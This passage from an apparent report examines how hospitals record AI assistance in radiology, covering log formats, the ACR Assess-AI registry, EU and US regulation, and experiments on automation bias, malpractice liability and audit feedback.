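| Record | Usual contents | Who can usually read it |
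|---|---|---|
| System log | Times, software version, raw output, and the reader's actions if the software captures them | The hospital's technical and quality staff, and the manufacturer if it hosts the log |
| Result stored with the images | The finding, its location and sometimes a score | Clinicians with access to the image archive, including those at hospitals that receive copies |
| Note in the patient's report | A sentence such as "AI marked a nodule; I disagree" | The referring doctor, the patient and clinicians who treat the patient later |

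The system log is the natural place to record display times and the pre-AI read, but the radiologist who made the decision may have no access to it. If the manufacturer hosts the log, the hospital could also lose it when the contract ends. An AI result stored with the images is likely to last longer. It lets a radiologist reading the patient's next X-ray see what the AI marked on the earlier one, but it does not show how the first radiologist responded.

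A note in the report reaches the most people but has the least detail. A family doctor who sees "Read with AI assistance" cannot tell whether the radiologist and the AI agreed. The three records are most useful together, and linking them requires the same examination number on each. Lawyers may be able to obtain all three after a missed diagnosis, and that prospect could affect radiologists' decisions.

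### Formats for storing and exchanging results

Hospitals store medical images in a standard format called DICOM, which attaches details such as the patient's name and scanner type to each image. DICOM also includes structured reports, which hold findings as coded entries instead of free text. For the invented X-ray, a structured report could contain codes for "nodule" and for the right upper lung, the coordinates of the outline, a diameter in millimetres and a reference to the image.

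Any software that reads the codes can then find every X-ray on which the AI marked a nodule. Some products could instead save a copy of the image with "nodule 62%" written across it. That copy would give a radiologist the same information, but other software could not search it reliably.

Two developers could still encode the same nodule in different ways. IHE tries to prevent this with a profile called AI Results (AIR). The profile, described in IHE's *AI Results*, defines basic result types, a DICOM encoding for each, the messages that move results between systems, and minimum requirements for displaying them. IHE Europe lists findings, measurements, locations and regions among the result types.

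The display requirements matter for an audit trail because a stored result is poor evidence of what a reader saw if viewers show it differently. At IHE's testing events, a person monitoring the test checks how each viewer displays sample results, according to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*. But the *AI Results Technical Framework Supplement (AIR)* from SIIM, an imaging informatics society, describes the profile as a supplement for trial implementation dated July 2022, so a hospital can't assume that its products follow it.

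AIR covers the AI's result. IHE's trial profile AIRA (AI Result Assessment for Imaging) covers the reader's response to that result. Kämmerer (2026) places AIRA in a reporting workflow with six other profiles, including one for managing the AI analysis and one for the final diagnostic report. A complete audit trail would probably need several of these profiles to work together, often in products from different companies.

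A radiologist can assess each AI finding explicitly by clicking "accept" or "reject" beside it. Software can also infer the assessment by comparing the AI's findings with the signed report, which takes none of the radiologist's time but involves guesswork. If the AI marked a small collapsed lung and the report does not mention one, the radiologist may have rejected the finding, overlooked it or considered it too minor to report. Neither method replaces a pre-AI read, because the radiologist has already seen the AI's findings.

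### How a registry compares AI results with reports

A hospital can learn more from its records by comparing them with those of other hospitals. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, launched the Assess-AI registry for this purpose in late 2024. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining.

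The data reach the registry in three parts, which Bialecki (2024), in *Assess-AI Ingest Specification*, sets out in detail:

1. The AI result, which must include the examination number, the question the AI answered, its answer, the manufacturer, model and software version, and the date of the analysis.
2. The text of the radiologist's report, once it is final.
3. Technical details from the image file, such as the manufacturer of the scanner.

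ACR's software replaces the patient, examination and physician numbers with codes before submission, and only the hospital can trace the codes back. It also removes any health information it detects in the report text that could identify the patient.

The registry then calculates concordance, which is how often the AI and the report agree. ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes monthly charts for each facility and algorithm, with a comparison to other facilities, although users cannot see another organisation's figures. A single hospital may not know why its concordance has fallen. If concordance has also fallen at other hospitals with the same new scanner, but nowhere else, the scanner is a likely cause. These comparisons are useful because scores can depend heavily on equipment, as iCAD's figures for different mammography scanners show.

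The October 2024 specification is much less useful for studying how radiologists use AI. Its minimum fields for an AI result do not include the threshold, what appeared on the screen, the radiologist's read before seeing the AI result, or the reason for an override. Its spreadsheet examples give the date of the analysis but not the time, so they cannot show whether the result arrived before the radiologist opened the image. The examples also record results as categories, such as whether a collapsed lung is present and on which side. A hospital that submitted only categories could not use the registry to check calibration.

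Concordance also differs from accuracy, because the report may be wrong and the AI may have influenced it. If radiologists came to trust a tool more and accepted more of its mistakes, concordance would rise and the tool would seem to have improved.

### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose a hospital uses AI on 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer, and the final report agrees with the AI in 950 of them. A log without a pre-AI read contains nothing else about the AI's influence. With a pre-AI read, the same invented cases might divide like this:

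| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The reader and the AI agreed from the start | 900 |
| The reader switched to the AI's answer and was right to do so | 35 |
| The reader switched to the AI's answer and was wrong to do so | 15 |
| The reader disagreed and kept the original answer | 50 |

Three hospitals could all report a 95% agreement rate between readers and the AI, even if the AI affected their diagnoses differently. At the first, readers made 35 corrections and 15 new errors after seeing the AI's output, a net gain of 20 correct diagnoses. At the second, 15 switches might have been right and 35 wrong, a net loss of 20. At the third, readers might have agreed with the AI in 950 cases from the start and never changed their minds.

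The hospital can measure appropriate reliance if it also finds out who was right in the 50 cases where the reader kept a different answer from the AI's. Suppose the reader was right in 40 of them and the AI in 10. The AI was then right in 45 of the 100 cases where it and the reader initially disagreed. Readers accepted the AI's answer in 35 of the 45 cases where it was right (78%) and rejected it in 40 of the 55 cases where it was wrong (73%).

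Readers' final answers were therefore right in 75 of the 100 disputed cases, compared with 55 if they had never followed the AI and 45 if they had always followed it. An AI that is right less often than the reader in disputed cases can still help if the reader is good at recognising when the AI is right.

The hospital needs a reference standard for only the 100 disputed cases to calculate these figures. In the other 900, the reader and the AI agreed from the start. They may have shared some errors, but the AI did not change the reader's answers.

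Readers sometimes change their minds when they look at an image again, so a changed diagnosis after seeing the AI's output does not prove that the AI influenced them. The hospital could estimate how often this happens by withholding the AI's output in a random sample of cases and asking readers to look twice. Readers may also be careless on the first read if they know that the AI's answer will follow. They would then correct more of their own mistakes after seeing it, and the AI would seem more helpful than it is.

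### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Most software that helps diagnose disease is in this group. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

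| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and where relevant on interpreting its output and logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it |
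| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |

Article 12 gives the purposes of the log but does not list the fields it must contain for medical imaging. It lists fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. An imaging tool could probably comply by logging times, versions, outputs and faults, and the Act does not require a pre-AI read.

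The six-month minimum is too short for checking many diagnoses. If a hospital deleted its logs after six months, it could not find out whether the AI had marked an interval cancer diagnosed a year after screening, or whether a reader had dismissed the mark. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so a breast screening programme would have good reason to keep its logs longer.

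Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. But knowing that a system can be wrong may not prevent the bias, as the NASA flight experiment showed. Developers could try to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual or a display that makes readers check the result, and the Act does not specify which.

#### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

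For medical devices, this is a year later than the original date, which a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives as 2 August 2027. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date was delayed because the technical standards, the assessment systems and the European Commission's guidelines were still unfinished. The standards may specify what a log must contain in more detail than the Act does.

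Lawmakers also considered how far the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety rules, and in May 2026 they provisionally agreed to exempt machinery from its direct application. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the full text was available, reports that medical devices did not get a comparable exemption and predicts that their makers will have to comply with both the Act and the EU's medical device rules. The law firms' summaries of the final Omnibus are consistent with this, since they list medical devices among the products for which the Act's duties begin in August 2028.

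### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties for all high-risk systems. The FDA regulates imaging AI as a medical device, and separate federal rules cover the software that holds patients' health records.

#### FDA guidance on AI devices

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it describes as advice on what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage a device throughout its life. FDA specifically requested comments on its approach to performance monitoring and the types of information users should receive, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*.

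The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. FDA guidance contains nonbinding recommendations, so even after it is final, manufacturers will be free to use another approach that satisfies the law. It can still have a large practical effect, because companies that follow it have a better idea of what FDA's reviewers expect.

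US law exempts some decision-support software from the device rules. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify even if it meets this condition, so the exemption gives imaging companies no incentive to make their software transparent.

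FDA may rely more on records in future for generative AI, including tools that draft reports. It published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Reviewers of a drafting tool would need the original draft as well as the signed report, because the radiologist may have corrected the draft's mistakes.

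#### Rules for health-record software

ONC, a federal office, runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, can lose money if their software is not certified. In January 2024, ONC issued a rule that revised the programme's requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to provide detailed information, often called a model card, about predictive tools they supplied as part of certified software.

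A model card describes the model as a whole, including its purpose, development data and test results. It does not show how reliable the result is for a particular patient. The requirement also had limited reach in radiology, because hospitals often buy imaging AI separately and display its results in the image archive.

A final rule that ONC published on 28 October 2026 removes the requirement for model cards, along with related risk management duties, from 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. If those reports are accurate, few of the people the model cards were meant for used them. However, the reports came from the companies that had to produce the cards, and hospital managers could have found them useful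 when choosing a product even if clinicians did not.

The new rule still requires feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, such as prompts that follow a clinical guideline. This feedback resembles an override record because it can show what the clinician did after seeing a prompt. But the requirement does not cover predictive models, which include most AI tools.

Holland & Knight (2026) noted in January that ONC had also proposed to drop its requirement for audit reports. The final rule kept all the privacy and security requirements, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The federal HIPAA Security Rule separately requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.

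These logs are mainly for detecting people who open or alter records without permission. They might show that R17 opened the invented X-ray at 10:14, but not that an outline and "62%" appeared on the screen half a minute later. A hospital could therefore comply with US rules on audit logs and still have no record of how AI affected a diagnosis.

### No general duty to show a score for each case

Neither the AI Act nor ONC's rules require an AI tool to display a confidence score for each case. FDA's guidance could recommend a score but not require one, although FDA can set conditions for a particular product when authorising it.

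Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a confidence score for each case. It requires the provider to state how accurate the system is and, where relevant, to help users interpret its output. But the stated accuracy is an average over many cases, so a manufacturer could report that its software marks 90% of cancers and leaves 80% of healthy women unmarked, yet show image readers only an outline with no score.

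Article 13's duty to help users interpret the output may be more useful if a manufacturer chooses to display a number. A manual that gives conflicting explanations of its score, as iCAD's does, would meet that duty poorly. An explanation in the manual also won't help a reader who never opens it.

Hospitals that want more than this have to ask for it when they buy the software. A contract could require the manufacturer to supply the raw scores, record what each reader saw and when, store a pre-AI read, and give the hospital a copy of the log before the contract ends. These features are easier to add before installation, and a pre-AI read can't be recovered if nobody recorded it at the time.

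## Do clinicians decide differently when the AI's result stays on record?

An audit trail might change the decisions it records. Dratsch expected readers who feel accountable to resist the AI's mistakes better, but readers who know that the AI's result will stay in the patient's file may instead hesitate to contradict it. Only one published experiment seems to have compared radiologists' decisions with and without a lasting record of the AI's result. The radiologists followed wrong results slightly more often when they expected the results to stay on file, but the difference is too small to rely on.

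### An experiment with kept and deleted results

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues ran the experiment between September 2020 and January 2022 and published it in *European Radiology* in 2023. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Biopsies had confirmed lung cancer in half of the patients, and CT scans had shown no nodule or mass in the others. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

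They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and an experimenter read the label aloud. The researchers said that each session tested a different AI program, but the labels were the same every time. Twelve labels were wrong: eight X-rays of healthy patients were labelled "abnormal", and four X-rays of patients with cancer were labelled "normal".

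In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another they said the results would not be saved. In the last session, the results again stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious region on each X-ray labelled "abnormal".

| Session | False positives (8 healthy patients labelled "abnormal") | False negatives (4 cancers labelled "normal") |
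|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results kept, with outlines | 80.5% | 20.7% |

*Errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels, from Bernstein and colleagues (2023).*

Keeping the AI's results on record raised false positives by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03) and false negatives by 6.3 points (p = 0.13). Wrong AI labels had a far larger effect, raising false positives by 29 points and false negatives by 24 points even when the radiologists believed the results would not be saved.

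False negatives fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with outlines (p = 0.04), which is surprising because the four cancers labelled "normal" had no outline. The researchers suggest that the outlines saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for these. But the session with outlines always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice could also explain the improvement. The fall in false positives from 86.0% to 80.5% could be due to chance (p = 0.19). No session combined outlines with deleted results, so the experiment cannot show whether using both would help more than either alone.

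### A difference of about two readings

The researchers analysed data from only five of the six radiologists. The sixth had guessed that the experiment might be about the radiologists' behaviour, and had not noticed that some results were supposed to stay on file and others were not.

Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 readings per session. The false positive rates therefore correspond to about 34 errors when the AI's results stayed on file and 32 when they did not. The four missed cancers account for 20 readings per session, and the two conditions differ by about one reading. These counts are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

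Two readings seem too few to be significant evidence. Suppose that exactly two answers changed between the sessions, both for the worse when the results stayed on file. If the record had no effect, each change was equally likely to go either way, so both would go in the same direction half the time. The published p-value of 0.03 depends on the model's assumptions about how readers and cases vary, and five readers provide little information about that variation.

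The comparisons are also not independent, because both use the session with kept results and no outlines as the baseline. That session was the worst of the four on both kinds of error. If the radiologists happened to do badly in it, deleting the results and adding outlines would both seem to help.

Bernstein's team argues that the effect is probably larger in a hospital, since the radiologists in the experiment knew no patient could be harmed and nobody could sue them. That is plausible, but the experiment also drew much more attention to the record than a hospital would. The researchers mentioned the record in the instructions, when they read out the AI's results, and on the evaluation sheet. A radiologist whose hospital stores every AI result may stop thinking about the record after a week.

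Deleting the AI's results would also be a poor remedy if it made radiologists ignore correct ones. The radiologists did better with correct labels than without AI in all three AI sessions, but the main article does not compare kept and deleted results on those X-rays. A hospital that deleted its results would be less able to trace errors and may get no benefit in return.

### Why agreeing might be the safer choice

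The researchers attribute this to radiologists protecting themselves. If a radiologist overrules an "abnormal" label and the patient turns out to have cancer, the stored label shows that the AI had flagged the problem in time.

We can express this with the decision rule from the start of the report. In that example, a false alarm was 1/9 as bad as a missed disease, which put the threshold at 10%. Suppose that a stored "abnormal" label makes a missed disease twice as bad for the reader, because it makes losing a lawsuit more likely. The ratio becomes 1/18 and the threshold falls to about 5%. A reader who puts the chance of cancer at 7% would then clear the patient if the label weren't stored but recommend a scan if it were, despite having the same information about the patient in both cases.

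Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of disagreements. In the invented hospital from the previous section, readers overruled the AI in 50 cases and were right in 40. Those 40 patients have no reason to sue over the diagnosis. A court could only see some of the other ten, in which the AI was right, so overruling the AI would look like a mistake in general even though it was usually right.

This explanation predicts more false positives when the AI's results stay on file. It gives little reason to expect more false negatives, because a reader who recommends a scan against a "normal" label runs almost no legal risk. In the experiment, however, false negatives increased about as much as false positives. The numbers are too small to reject the explanation, but they do not specifically support it. Readers may dislike being seen to disagree with the AI, or the differences may be due to chance.

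*Radiologist burnout*, a review, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, the third most common source they named. The review also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images.

### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Whether the worry is justified depends partly on how jurors react to a record showing that the radiologist and the AI disagreed. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what they heard about the AI.

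| What the jurors heard | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI had found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

*Results of the NEJM AI study, as summarised by 2 Minute Medicine. The two figures given here as "about 64%" are 63.5% and 65.2%, but the summary is inconsistent about which is which.*

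Jurors were clearly harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when both had missed it. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI also missed the disease. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that verdicts in those cases did not differ significantly from verdicts in cases with no AI (p = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer).

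These results are consistent with the idea that a stored "abnormal" label increases a radiologist's legal risk from a miss, but they do not show that radiologists change their diagnoses because of it. The jurors also had far less information than a real jury, which would hear expert witnesses testify on whether a careful radiologist could have missed the bleed.

#### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

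The false omission rate is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. When jurors learned this rate, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from half to about a third. In the lung cancer case, the drop was smaller, at 7 to 9 percentage points. Jurors may have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed, one it did miss must have been hard to see.

When a radiologist dismisses a positive result from the AI, the equivalent figure is the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong. In the earlier screening example, the software marks about 204 of every 1,000 women, and 199 of those marks are false alarms. A jury that knew only about the dismissal might think it reckless, but a radiologist who never dismissed a mark would recall a fifth of the women screened. Bernstein says presenting error rates can reduce the penalty in such cases too.

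A hospital could therefore make its audit trail fairer to radiologists by storing the AI's error rates with each result, which is possible if the log identifies the software version and threshold. But the error rates could also encourage radiologists to accept wrong "normal" results, because they have less to fear if jurors are lenient when a radiologist and a usually reliable AI both miss a disease.

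#### Reading once or twice

In a second mock-juror study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Bernstein's team varied the radiologist's workflow. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A patient with a suspected stroke had a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI flagged a bleed, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury.

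About 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had breached their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. Only 53% did when the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* uses the same hypothetical case as the team's earlier 2025 study, so their results can be roughly compared. In the 2025 study, 73% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI. Reading the scan twice seems to remove most or all of this increase, although the two studies asked jurors slightly different questions.

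AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the AI and reward the more deliberate process of reading twice. Deference is an odd description of this case, because the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. Jurors may instead have rewarded effort. Testing a case in which the radiologist looked twice, with the AI's result on the screen both times, would show whether jurors care about the independent first read or only about the second look.

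If jurors value an independent read, a time-stamped pre-AI read would help a radiologist prove it took place. The audit trail would then protect a radiologist who disagreed with the AI as well as exposing the disagreement. But it could also count against a radiologist whose first read was correct and who abandoned it after seeing a wrong AI result. The study does not show how jurors would treat that radiologist, because in its case the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong throughout.

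A workflow that lowers legal risk also does not necessarily improve diagnosis, and there is only weak evidence that reading the images before seeing the AI's result prevents errors. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein says the best way to compare workflows is to have radiologists read the same cases under each one.

#### Countries where experts decide

In Germany, judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians judge such cases differently from lay people. Their case concerned the dose of a cancer drug, so the study is only indirect evidence about imaging.

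The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. The table arranges the answers by the dose the patient received, which separates the effect of disagreeing with the AI from the effect of departing from standard care.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
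|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

*Average rating of how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7, from Tacconelli and colleagues. The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an apparent misprint.*

In every comparison, the same treatment received a higher rating when the AI had recommended it. US adults' ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too judged a doctor more harshly for giving a non-standard dose against the AI's advice than for giving it with the AI's support. Two of the six differences, those for physicians judging a standard dose and German adults judging a non-standard dose, could easily be due to chance.

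The US results agree with an earlier experiment on 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), so this reaction seems fairly stable over time. The physicians came from four university hospitals and were not necessarily experienced court experts. Still, a stored disagreement may not be harmless for a radiologist in a country without juries.

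The AI's agreement helped doctors in these experiments but made no significant difference in the *NEJM AI* study, possibly because the drug experiments compared agreement only with disagreement. The radiology study made the same comparison and found a large gap, but it also included a case without AI. The results for that case suggest that most of the gap comes from a penalty for disagreeing.

### Accountability for accuracy is different

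Experiments outside medicine better support Dratsch's view that accountability reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different parts of their performance in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

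*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

The same method is less certain to work on professionals. Imposed accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues, but a later analysis found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in students and pilots. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this pattern does not show that a hospital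 could improve its radiologists' performance by making them feel accountable.

These experiments do not contradict the one that compared kept and deleted results, because they varied different conditions. A student who has to answer for accuracy gains nothing by agreeing with a wrong aid, but a radiologist may gain something by agreeing when disagreements stay on file, because whoever reviews the file will also see the AI's answer.

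A clinician who must answer for every error has more to lose from both missed disease and false alarms. If the penalties for both double, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold for calling a case positive. But avoiding errors now matters more, so it makes sense to spend longer looking at the image. A record that only raises the penalty for overruling an "abnormal" label changes the ratio. This lowers the threshold, and the clinician can avoid the penalty by agreeing with the label without looking any harder.

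Bernstein's team made the radiologists accountable for accuracy in every session. To encourage effort, the researchers said they would compare each radiologist's performance with that of the others, although they had no plans to do so. The radiologists still followed most of the wrong "abnormal" labels. Because this accountability was constant, the comparison between kept and deleted results concerns only whether the AI's answer stayed on record.

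Research on accountability in general suggests that keeping the AI's result on record could improve or worsen clinicians' decisions. In a review of accountability at work, Hall (2015) notes that it can either weaken or amplify cognitive biases. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that people may decide less well when they try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. A stored AI result makes that easy, because a clinician can guess that a later reviewer will compare the report with it.

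A hospital can choose how it uses its audit trail to hold readers accountable. If it investigates only the cases in which a reader overruled the AI, readers can avoid scrutiny by agreeing. Reviewing a random sample of the cases in which they agreed as well would make it risky to follow a wrong result too. Reviewers could judge the image before seeing the AI's and the first reader's conclusions, so that neither answer seems obvious in hindsight. None of the experiments described here tested such a review on radiologists.

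### Sending the record back to the reader

A log can also change practice if the hospital uses it for audit and feedback, which means measuring a clinician's performance, comparing it with a standard, and reporting the result back to the clinician. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has collected 292 randomised trials of audit and feedback, most of them with physicians.

The latest edition of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* (2026) combines 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback. Feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. An earlier edition with 140 trials found a median improvement of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of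 national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

Feedback tended to work better when it concerned an individual clinician rather than a team, compared that clinician with top performers, included a plan for improvement, and involved a respected colleague the clinician knew. It also worked better when initial performance was poor. Comparing clinicians with their peers' average had no clear benefit. A dashboard that shows each radiologist their agreement rate beside the department's average would therefore lack most of the features associated with success.

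Trials that gave clinicians repeated feedback showed smaller effects, whereas the earlier edition had found larger ones. Most of these comparisons are between different trials, so the features of the feedback may not have caused the differences in effect. The results are still a reason to be cautious about assuming that constant data from an AI log would be better than an occasional discussion.

The review covers evidence only up to June 2020, mostly on prescribing and ordering tests, where clinicians can usually check their decisions against a guideline. Radiologists have no guideline for checking whether the AI is right about a particular shadow, and they may not find out for a year or more.

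Feedback might also reduce the unnecessary follow-up scans that keeping the AI's results could encourage. The 2025 meta-analysis *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* combined six studies of feedback intended to reduce low-value care. The odds of giving such care fell by 18%, but the confidence interval runs from a 33% reduction to no change, and the researchers rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

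In the invented hospital, the AI was wrong in 55 of the 100 disputed cases, and readers rejected its answer in 40 of those, or 73%. A typical gain of 6.2 points would raise this to 79%, which is three or four more correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases read. The hospital would also have to check that readers did not start rejecting more of the AI's correct answers.

Individual feedback would be difficult with so few disputes. If ten radiologists shared those 1,000 cases equally, each would have five or six in which they initially disagreed with a wrong AI result. One different decision would change a radiologist's score by about 18 points, so a comparison with the best performer would mostly reflect luck. The hospital could collect several years of cases for each radiologist, but the software would probably change in the meantime. It could also discuss the disputed cases with all ten radiologists.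 That wouldn't measure individual performance, but each radiologist could learn from 55 of the AI's mistakes instead of five or six.
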